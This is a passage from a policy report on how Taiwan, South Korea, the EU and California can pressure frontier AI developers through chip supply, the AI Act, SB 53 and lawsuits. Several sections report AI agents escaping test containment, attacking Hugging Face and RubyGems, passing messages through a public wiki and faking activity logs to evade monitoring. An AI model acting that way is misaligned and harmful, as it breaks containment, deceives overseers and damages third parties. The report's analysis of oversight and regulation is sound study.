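Other countries did much less. Prices fell after 2011, the main American rare earth mining company went bankrupt in 2015, and China still refines about 90% of the world's supply. A supplier's leverage fades only if someone keeps paying for alternatives after the crisis has passed. Governments are more likely to do that for AI chips than they were for rare earths, because the chip market is much larger.

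Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American chip controls have lost force in this way, by pushing China to build a cheaper chip industry of its own. They point out that Beijing discouraged Chinese AI companies from buying Nvidia's H200 processor, which was better than any Chinese chip, to get them to buy domestic chips instead. This shows a government accepting worse chips to develop a substitute. But China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls, and it still has far less compute than the United States. The controls probably held back Chinese AI developers at first and later strengthened Chinese chipmakers.

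Taiwan and South Korea may lose leverage even if they never use it, because customers can see the risk of being cut off. TSMC can hold a record share of the market while Taiwan's share falls, if more production moves to Arizona and Japan. Taiwan's government tries to slow this by requiring TSMC to keep its newest processes at home.

Leicht suggests in *The Awareness Gap* that countries left behind by AI might use a link in the supply chain to slow its progress, as a "desperation move". Because this power is short-lived, it suits an emergency better than a lasting policy. A threat to stop memory shipments might support a demand that developers could meet within weeks, such as pausing one dangerous training run, if the government learned of the run in time. The threat would be a poor way to enforce a permanent limit on the pace of AI development, because buyers would spend the following years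 building factories elsewhere.

### An estimate for Taiwan and South Korea

| Question | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the AI trajectory would change? | Pace, within months, through the supply of new processors | Pace, within months, through the memory each processor needs |
| Through which channel? | Control over supply, by an order to TSMC | Control over supply, by an order to SK Hynix and Samsung |
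| At what cost to the target? | Extreme at first, falling as factories open elsewhere | Very high at first, falling as Micron expands |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Its main export industry, and possibly American protection against China | Chip revenue, licences for factories in China, tariffs and strain on the alliance |
| Compared with what counterfactual? | No change in American developers' conduct so far; Washington already decides many of TSMC's Chinese sales | No change in American developers' conduct so far; Washington already restricts memory sales to China |

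Neither Taiwan nor South Korea is likely to slow an American developer by threatening to cut off its supplies, except perhaps in an emergency that the US government also recognised. Both could more easily ask their chipmakers for production figures. TSMC knows how many AI processors it makes and for which designers, and the memory makers know how much memory goes into them. If the two governments collected these figures and shared them in confidence with other governments, they could estimate how fast the world's compute was growing without relying on what developers disclose. The companies would object to revealing trade secrets, but the US government would have much less reason to retaliate than over a single cancelled shipment.

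## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union can close a market of about 450 million people to AI developers, but it can't withhold chipmaking equipment, because its member states decide their own export controls. Through its AI Act, in force since August 2024, the EU uses access to that market to demand safety work from companies that build their models elsewhere. Much of the Act concerns "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the EU has postponed the duties for these uses to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

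### What the Act requires of model makers

Every maker of a general-purpose model that sells in the EU must document the model and give information to companies that build products on it. The maker must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

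Makers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models as well. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Article 55 then requires it to do four things:

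- test the model, including by attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and intrusion

These duties are broad, and the Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough or how secure a data centre must be. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A company that doesn't sign has to show this in some other way.

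### What the Code adds

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires signatories to write a framework that sets out in advance how much risk they will accept and what they will do as a model approaches that level. For each model they must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They report the results to the AI Office when they put the model on the EU market. In most cases they must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model.

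The chapter sets deadlines for the incident reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A signatory has five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has disrupted critical infrastructure.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules overreach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

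xAI accepted the part about catastrophic risk and rejected the part about training data. One reason may be that the copyright rules reach further into a developer's business. The Act's preamble applies them wherever the training takes place, so a developer that leaves out European publishers' work at their request has less data for the model it sells everywhere. A risk assessment takes nothing out of the product.

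### What a developer could lose

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model, even if the model itself breaks no rule.

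The bargaining condition used earlier, c < q × L, shows what these penalties could achieve. The hypothetical developer in that example earns $40 billion a year, 15% of it in one regulator's market, and would lose $3 billion from a one-year ban there. If the regulator is the AI Office, the maximum fine would add $1.2 billion to that loss.

| Demand | Cost to the developer | Lowest q at which it complies, fine only | Lowest q, fine and one-year ban |
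|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests | $50 million | about 4% | about 1% |
| Three-month delay in the EU | $525 million | about 44% | about 13% |
| Three-month delay worldwide | $3.5 billion | none | about 83% |

The threat of a fine is enough to make a developer, even one that thinks punishment is unlikely, run tests and produce documents, but not to make it slow its work worldwide. The AI Office can't order a worldwide slowdown either, because it can only restrict a model within the EU.

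### The AI Office's first four months

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies. The questions covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about Article 55.

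By then the agents' attack on Hugging Face was public. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission said OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. On 11 September researchers disclosed that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. The same day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models.

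According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident, although the Act required it to. The reporting duty already applied in May, but the AI Office could not yet fine anyone for breaking it. The Act has worked only in part. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, told a regulator in Brussels about another failure in its own testing, which it would have had little reason to do without the law, but it left out the more serious RubyGems incident until other people found it.

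Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, as Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) also reports. In November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) confirmed that the office had asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result. A panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June, helped write the questions.

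By late November the Commission had announced no fine and no finding against either company, but little time had passed for an EU investigation. Under another law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined X 120 million euros in December 2025, two years after opening the case. But AI developers may release several generations of models in two years, and a finding about a model they have already retired would do little good.

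The AI Office is also small. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit that evaluates models. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said in the autumn that enforcement was not at the level he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the Parliament, wrote in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Without that capacity, a developer risks a fine mainly for what it admits or what journalists discover.

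### The 2022 forecast

In August 2022, two years before the Act became law, Siegmann and Anderljung expected that only parts of it would spread beyond the EU, both de facto, with companies following its rules elsewhere, and de jure, with other governments adopting similar rules. Anderljung now sits on the panel of experts that advises the AI Office.

Their case for de facto diffusion built on Bradford's conditions, including the cost of selling different versions in different markets. Part of that cost can come from what they called "early forking". If a rule affects a feature that engineers settle early in development, a company needs two lines of development to sell both a compliant and a non-compliant version, and may find it cheaper to sell the compliant version everywhere. They thought diffusion was most likely for high-risk products, which they put at 5 to 15% of the EU's AI market,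 and especially for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software. They expected less diffusion in credit scoring and government uses, where companies already adapt products to each region.

Nobody can test that main prediction yet, because the high-risk duties don't apply until the end of 2027. Siegmann and Anderljung also noted that lawmakers might add rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal hardly covered, and that these rules might also have effects abroad. Lawmakers did add them in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the models famous, and most of the large American developers signed the Code.

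The forecast of de jure diffusion has been less accurate. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the high-risk rules could become the world's gold standard and that countries trading heavily with the EU would be especially likely to copy them. CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that only Peru had laws echoing the Act and that Canada and Brazil were drafting similar ones. Canada's bill had in fact lapsed when its Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, and Brazil's Senate had passed its bill a month earlier, after industry weakened some provisions. Norway is adopting the Act itself, as its agreement with the EU generally requires for single-market laws. Britain, Japan, Switzerland, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand chose lighter approaches.

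South Korea's AI Basic Act of December 2024 resembles the EU's Act in its language of risk and transparency, but it lets developers of "high-impact" systems assess themselves. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about 21,000 euros, which is too small to influence a frontier developer. CEPA's count is out of date, since Vietnam passed a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, but EU-style AI laws are still far from spreading as the GDPR did.

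CEPA gives several reasons why the Act has been slow to spread to other countries. It combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even EU lawyers find hard to follow. It also imposes heavy costs on companies before they sell anything, while many governments hope to attract AI companies. Countries that copied the GDPR could hope for easier data transfers from Europe, but the AI Act offers no comparable reward.

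### Companies that cite the Act

The most commonly cited evidence for de facto diffusion is a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of what 2,973 companies disclose about how they govern AI. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* reports that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU.

This percentage represents a small number of companies. Only 13% of the sample, or about 386 companies, had any formal framework for governing AI. Of these, 53%, or about 205, cited the Act, and 47% of those citing it were based outside the EU. That is roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, of which about 34 are American.

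A company's location is also a poor guide to whether it is acting voluntarily. Hajdari writes that these firms have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but also explains that it binds any company whose AI systems are used in the EU. If a Californian software company with customers in Munich mentions the Act, it may be describing a law that applies to it.

Even a company that cites the Act voluntarily may have changed nothing in practice, because adding a reference to a governance document takes little effort. Non-EU companies that cite the Act do better than EU ones on basics such as board oversight. But only 12.4% of all companies in the sample require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those haven't worked out how. Better evidence would compare what the same companies did before and after the Act, as Peukert and colleagues did with websites and the GDPR.

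### One model for every market

Companies could apply the Code worldwide without meaning to, if its measures change a model they sell everywhere. Skeptics argue that the Code changes only the paperwork. A developer trains one model, writes a report for Brussels and sells the same model in Texas without the report. On this view, the Code gives the AI Office information but doesn't make the model safer.

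Defenders of the Code reply that its most important measures apply to the model itself or to the company's computers, so American customers also benefit if a European rule leads a developer to find a fault. Each side is right about some of the Code's duties.

| Duty under the Act or the Code | Can a developer confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|
| Reports to the AI Office and the summary of training content | Yes, though anyone can read what it publishes |
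| Tests for dangerous abilities | Hardly, because a test result is true of the model everywhere |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Partly, by giving other markets a version with different final training |
| Filters that check requests and answers | Yes, by switching them on according to location |
| Protection of the weights | No, because a thief can steal any copy |
| Date of release | Yes |

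Many developers had adopted the measures that are hardest to confine to Europe before the Code existed. Anthropic published a safety framework in 2023, and 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Where a developer already follows a measure, the Code's requirement has influence only if the developer would otherwise have stopped.

Developers' documents contain a few hints of such influence. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework tracks. Three months later it announced it would sign the Code, which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025, but it credited its own research rather than the Code. OpenAI's case is more useful because the Code required it to assess a risk it had just stopped tracking. But signatories send their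 full model reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't easily check how thorough the new assessments are.

The Code's effect would be easiest to see in a developer that has weak safety practices and needs the European market. xAI might be such a company, since it signed the safety chapter and had published less about its testing than Anthropic or OpenAI. For the leading companies, the Code probably works mainly as a minimum standard that makes it harder to abandon a practice quietly when competition increases.

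### When developers keep models out of Europe

A developer can delay or withhold a model's release in Europe instead of changing the model. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, compared with the United States.

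The study then used public sources to find the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. It tentatively attributed 56 of them (82%) mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of compute or a product that did not yet support the right languages. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Companies held back image, audio and video features more often than text. The UK has much the same data protection law as the EU but saw fewer delays, which the study attributes to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

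The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay. This doesn't show that the Act is harmless, because its rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the AI Office could not enforce them during that time. The reasons for delays are also uncertain, because a company that dislikes a law has a motive to blame it for the delay of a product that wasn't ready.

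Still, the study gives some idea of how willing developers are to leave Europe. None of the four companies left, and delays became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. The EU waited for the world's best model only once, when Anthropic released the web version of Claude 3 Opus there 71 days after its American launch, but European programmers could use the model through Anthropic's developer interface from the first day.

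Meta was the exception, with about 26% of its releases delayed or withheld in the EU. Meta earned most of its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models, so it lost less by keeping a model out of Europe. It is also the company that refused to sign the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on paying users, so a threat from them to leave would be less believable. They could still threaten to hold back one model or feature for a few months, which would cost them little and might embarrass European politicians.

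Moderate safety duties therefore probably won't drive developers away from the EU, and a strict demand is more likely to delay a European launch than to slow development elsewhere. According to the GovAI study, by mid-2026 American national security measures, such as the June order against two Anthropic models, may have threatened Europe's access to frontier AI more than European regulation did.

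### Models used only inside a company

The incidents of summer 2026 happened during training and testing, before the companies had released the models. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, considers this exemption clear and told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

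The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that developers' duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A Commission official speaking anonymously to Euronews gave a narrower reading, saying that the AI Office won't police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so the attack would meet the condition of affecting the EU market.

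The two statements are consistent if the duties apply to a model that the developer later sells. The AI Office could then ask how the developer handled that model during training. The harder case is a model that the developer never sells but uses to write code or train its successor. The developer could argue that this model never reached any market and that the Act, as a product law, does not apply to it.

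*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) analyses four readings of Article 2 that would bring internal use within the Act, along with the exemptions that count against them. The article covers companies that put an AI system into service in the EU, users based there, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used there. An American developer with engineers in Dublin or Paris who work with an unreleased model might fall into one of these groups. The Act's preamble partly supports the opposite view, because it exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. But a model that writes most of the code for a commercial successor could well be essential to a product. No court has ruled on whether the Act covers internal use.

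The AI Office can get around some of this uncertainty because the companies it wants to question also sell models in Europe. OpenAI could refuse to answer questions about an unreleased model and defend that refusal in court. But a company with other models under review by the AI Office has reason to stay on good terms with it, and the same security team probably protects both released and unreleased models. The AI Office would have much less influence over a developer that sold nothing in Europe.

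### Pressure from Washington

In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In December his trade representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral, that could face restrictions in return. The EU depends on American chips and models, so the threat affects its AI plans as well as its exports.

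These threats mostly concerned other EU laws, and the Commission continued to enforce those laws. It fined Google 2.95 billion euros in September 2025 for abusing its position in advertising technology, a few weeks after the tariff threat. The threats' effect on the AI Act is harder to see. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Uuk, the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strongly, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries didn't follow. Fears about Europe's competitiveness had already slowed the Act's implementation. These two concerns might lead the Commission to start with questions rather than fines even without US pressure, so a slow start doesn't prove that the pressure worked.

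American politics also changed during 2026. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, the same day that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, spoke publicly about the AI Office's requests. The US government would struggle to call the EU's requests an attack on American companies while its own regulator is asking for much the same thing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI. The Financial Times reported that the EU then renewed its push for a global agreement, which Trump had resisted.

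Recalling an American model would test this tolerance far more than a questionnaire would, and could meet the kind of resistance that the airline charge did. European businesses that rely on the model would probably object too.

### An estimate for the European Union

| Question | Models sold in Europe | Models used only inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the AI trajectory would change? | Safety practice, mostly testing, documentation and incident reports, and sometimes the date of release in Europe | Internal use, so far only through questions about escapes |
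| Through which channel? | Market access, backed by fines | Market access, through the other models the company sells |
| At what cost to the target? | Low for tests and reports, compared with a fine of up to 3% of turnover | Low for answering questions, high if a rule slowed research |
| At what cost to the actor after escalation? | Possible tariffs, chip restrictions and delayed models, but little risk over information requests | A sharper dispute, since Washington may see a rule on work done in the United States |
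| Compared with what counterfactual? | Many signatories already had safety frameworks, so the Code mainly makes it harder to drop them | American authorities can ask the same questions with clearer legal powers |

The AI Office's best chance of changing developers' conduct worldwide is probably a narrow demand about containment. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted by Soares, suggests that regulators could require developers to restrict a model's internet access until they have fixed a safety problem. This would cost developers far less than delaying the model, and they have little reason to build a separate, less secure test environment for American customers.

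The Commission may be able to secure changes without first winning the argument about testing. Before it issues an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic might accept a binding commitment on containment to avoid a long case about what the Act covers.

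## California and the power of a developer's home state

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a California judge could order either company to hand over records or change how it runs a test. This leverage doesn't depend on a developer's sales, as the European Union's does.

### Why a home state differs from a market

In the United States, courts in the states where a company is registered and headquartered can hear almost any claim against it, wherever the events took place. Courts in other states can generally hear only claims connected with what the company did there. OpenAI is a Delaware company with its main office in San Francisco, as the Florida Attorney General notes in a lawsuit against it. Florida can sue over what ChatGPT tells people in Florida, but it would have more trouble suing over an agent that escaped from a test in San Francisco and attacked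 a company in another state. A Florida court would also need a California court's help to make a former OpenAI engineer testify.

A developer can leave a market by switching off its service there, but leaving California would mean moving its researchers, many of whom could take a job with a nearby rival instead. Moving its legal registration out of Delaware takes little more than paperwork and a vote, so Delaware has less power over the developer than California does. But the developer can also influence California by threatening to leave, because the state wants to keep the jobs and tax revenue.

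### What SB 53 requires

California's main law on frontier developers is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It doesn't require the developer to be based in California. Most of its duties apply only to companies that earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

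The law deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A large developer must:

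- publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and follow it
- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger
- send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally

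The last duty explicitly covers internal use, whereas the EU's AI Act leaves open whether it applies to such use. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, and how it handles the risk that the model gets around oversight. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. However, the developer decides how much risk to accept, and SB 53 doesn't let the state order it to stop using a model.

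SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. If one of them shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Late amendments narrowed this group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who trains models and notices a danger may have to rely on California's older, general protections.

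Only the attorney general can sue over the reporting and framework duties, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for the hypothetical developer used earlier, which earns $40 billion a year, is 1,200 times as large. If that developer had promised extra tests costing $50 million, it would save money by skipping them unless a court found more than 50 violations. The penalty can make a company publish a document, but probably won't make it do expensive work.

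### Stricter bills that failed

SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened in the debate. He argued that the bill covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The comparison below draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

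| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Who has duties | Developers, operators of computing clusters, auditors | Developers | Developers |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Optional, but developers disclose any they use | Same as SB 53 |
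| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Some employees | None |

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the late changes, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower rules and limited some categories of incident to those that had caused actual harm. Lawmakers also removed a requirement for yearly outside audits that they had added during the summer. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

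CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, an earlier set of voluntary commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. It also suggested that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on other states. For instance, an earlier version of RAISE would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk, but the final Act has no such rule.

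Six bills are a small sample, and Illinois is a partial exception. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts its law, SB 315, as one of three state laws on frontier AI, along with those of California and New York. SB 315 requires outside evaluations, a requirement that California dropped, but is otherwise close to SB 53. However, Illinois is not home to the leading developers and had fewer jobs to lose.

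### What developers do that they did not do before

If a bill passes because companies already do most of what it requires, it will change little at first. SB 53 says the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. Wiener's press release, published by the California Senate, says the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments".

The law has still added some duties. A developer is now legally required to follow its own framework, and if it makes a material change to it, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries about internal use, which no company had to do before. Like the EU's Code of Practice, these duties should matter most when a developer wants to drop a precaution.

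There is little evidence that any of this has changed how AI companies behave. In September 2026 state lawmakers thought it "unclear" whether the companies were following the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027, and that summary will be anonymized.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53, California's AI safety law. The state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Three of the law's four incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage to have already happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to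 elicit such behaviour. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so a stricter regulator might have argued that this category applied.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible for the bill's reporting requirement, which counted some failures that raised the risk of catastrophe before they hurt anyone. It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission about one of its agents' escapes, described in the previous section. EU rules led OpenAI to report more than its home state's AI law did, because they set a lower threshold.

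OpenAI had opposed SB 53 (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August 2026 it said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI was under scrutiny and had reason to appear cooperative, and a stronger law would also bind its rivals. Whatever its motive, OpenAI will now find it harder to oppose a stronger reporting rule.

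### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had already influenced OpenAI in 2025 through much older law. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later put its business into a subsidiary it controlled. It wanted to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, so that investors could hold ordinary shares. State attorneys general are responsible for protecting charitable assets, so Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware had a say in the plan.

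In October 2025 both said they would not oppose the restructuring, after OpenAI had accepted several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model.
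- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to how it is governed.

OpenAI also promised Bonta that it would stay in California. The conditions were milder than some charities wanted. The San Francisco Foundation and other petitioners had asked Bonta to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to independent nonprofits.

There is unusually clear evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the attorneys general. Its plan of December 2024 would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In May 2025 the company abandoned that part of the plan, and said it had done so after talks with the two attorneys general and with civic leaders. Elon Musk was also suing to stop the conversion, so the change can't be credited entirely to the attorneys general.

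The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed them not to block its restructuring. SoftBank, a large investor, had made part of its planned funding depend on the restructuring, so a refusal or a long court case would have put that money at risk. The threat to block it was also credible, and the conditions they set cost OpenAI little immediate revenue. These circumstances may not arise together again. Anthropic, Google and Meta were never charities, so no attorney general has the same power over them.

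The conditions also leave the important decisions to OpenAI's own foundation. Its committee can halt a release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face nine months later were running in internal training and tests. The committee may also review how the company develops its models, but that power did not stop the agents from escaping.

### The lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that do not mention AI: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community.

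The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment it knew to be flawed and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test its models under strict control. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since.

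The investigation has already produced an acknowledgment from OpenAI that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But according to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Being in the same city did not make the company cooperate, and Bonta may need a judge's order to get the rest.

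The financial threat is hard to estimate. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the Foundation and the company. The total would be $400,000 if the court treated 80 escapes as 80 violations, but $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users as a violation. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

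An injunction could change more than a fine could. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet or have someone monitor them at all hours, and could punish the company for disobeying. That would directly affect safety practice and internal use, which SB 53 regulates mostly by requiring documents. But Bonta must first win the case or settle and, as with an EU investigation, OpenAI may have replaced the models by then.

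### The federal government's attempts to override state law

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. It set up a task force to challenge them in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has contested each federal move since then, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

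Congress can override state law, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would replace those laws with federal duties built around safety frameworks like those in SB 53, though one safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

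None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard.

SB 53 is in a stronger legal position than California's car emission limits because it needs no federal waiver that Congress could cancel by a fast procedure. A law overriding SB 53 would normally need 60 votes in the Senate. Bonta's lawsuit may be safer still because it relies on a general law against misleading the public, which an override aimed at laws on AI development might not affect, depending on how the override is worded.

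### The case for and against state leadership

Supporters of state laws argue that these laws produce evidence Congress can use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many co-authors, describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI's risks before writing stricter rules. It also says that California needs stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents. Its contributors know the field from several sides, which is useful but could also bias the report. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI and a third has moved to the state office that receives reports under SB 53.

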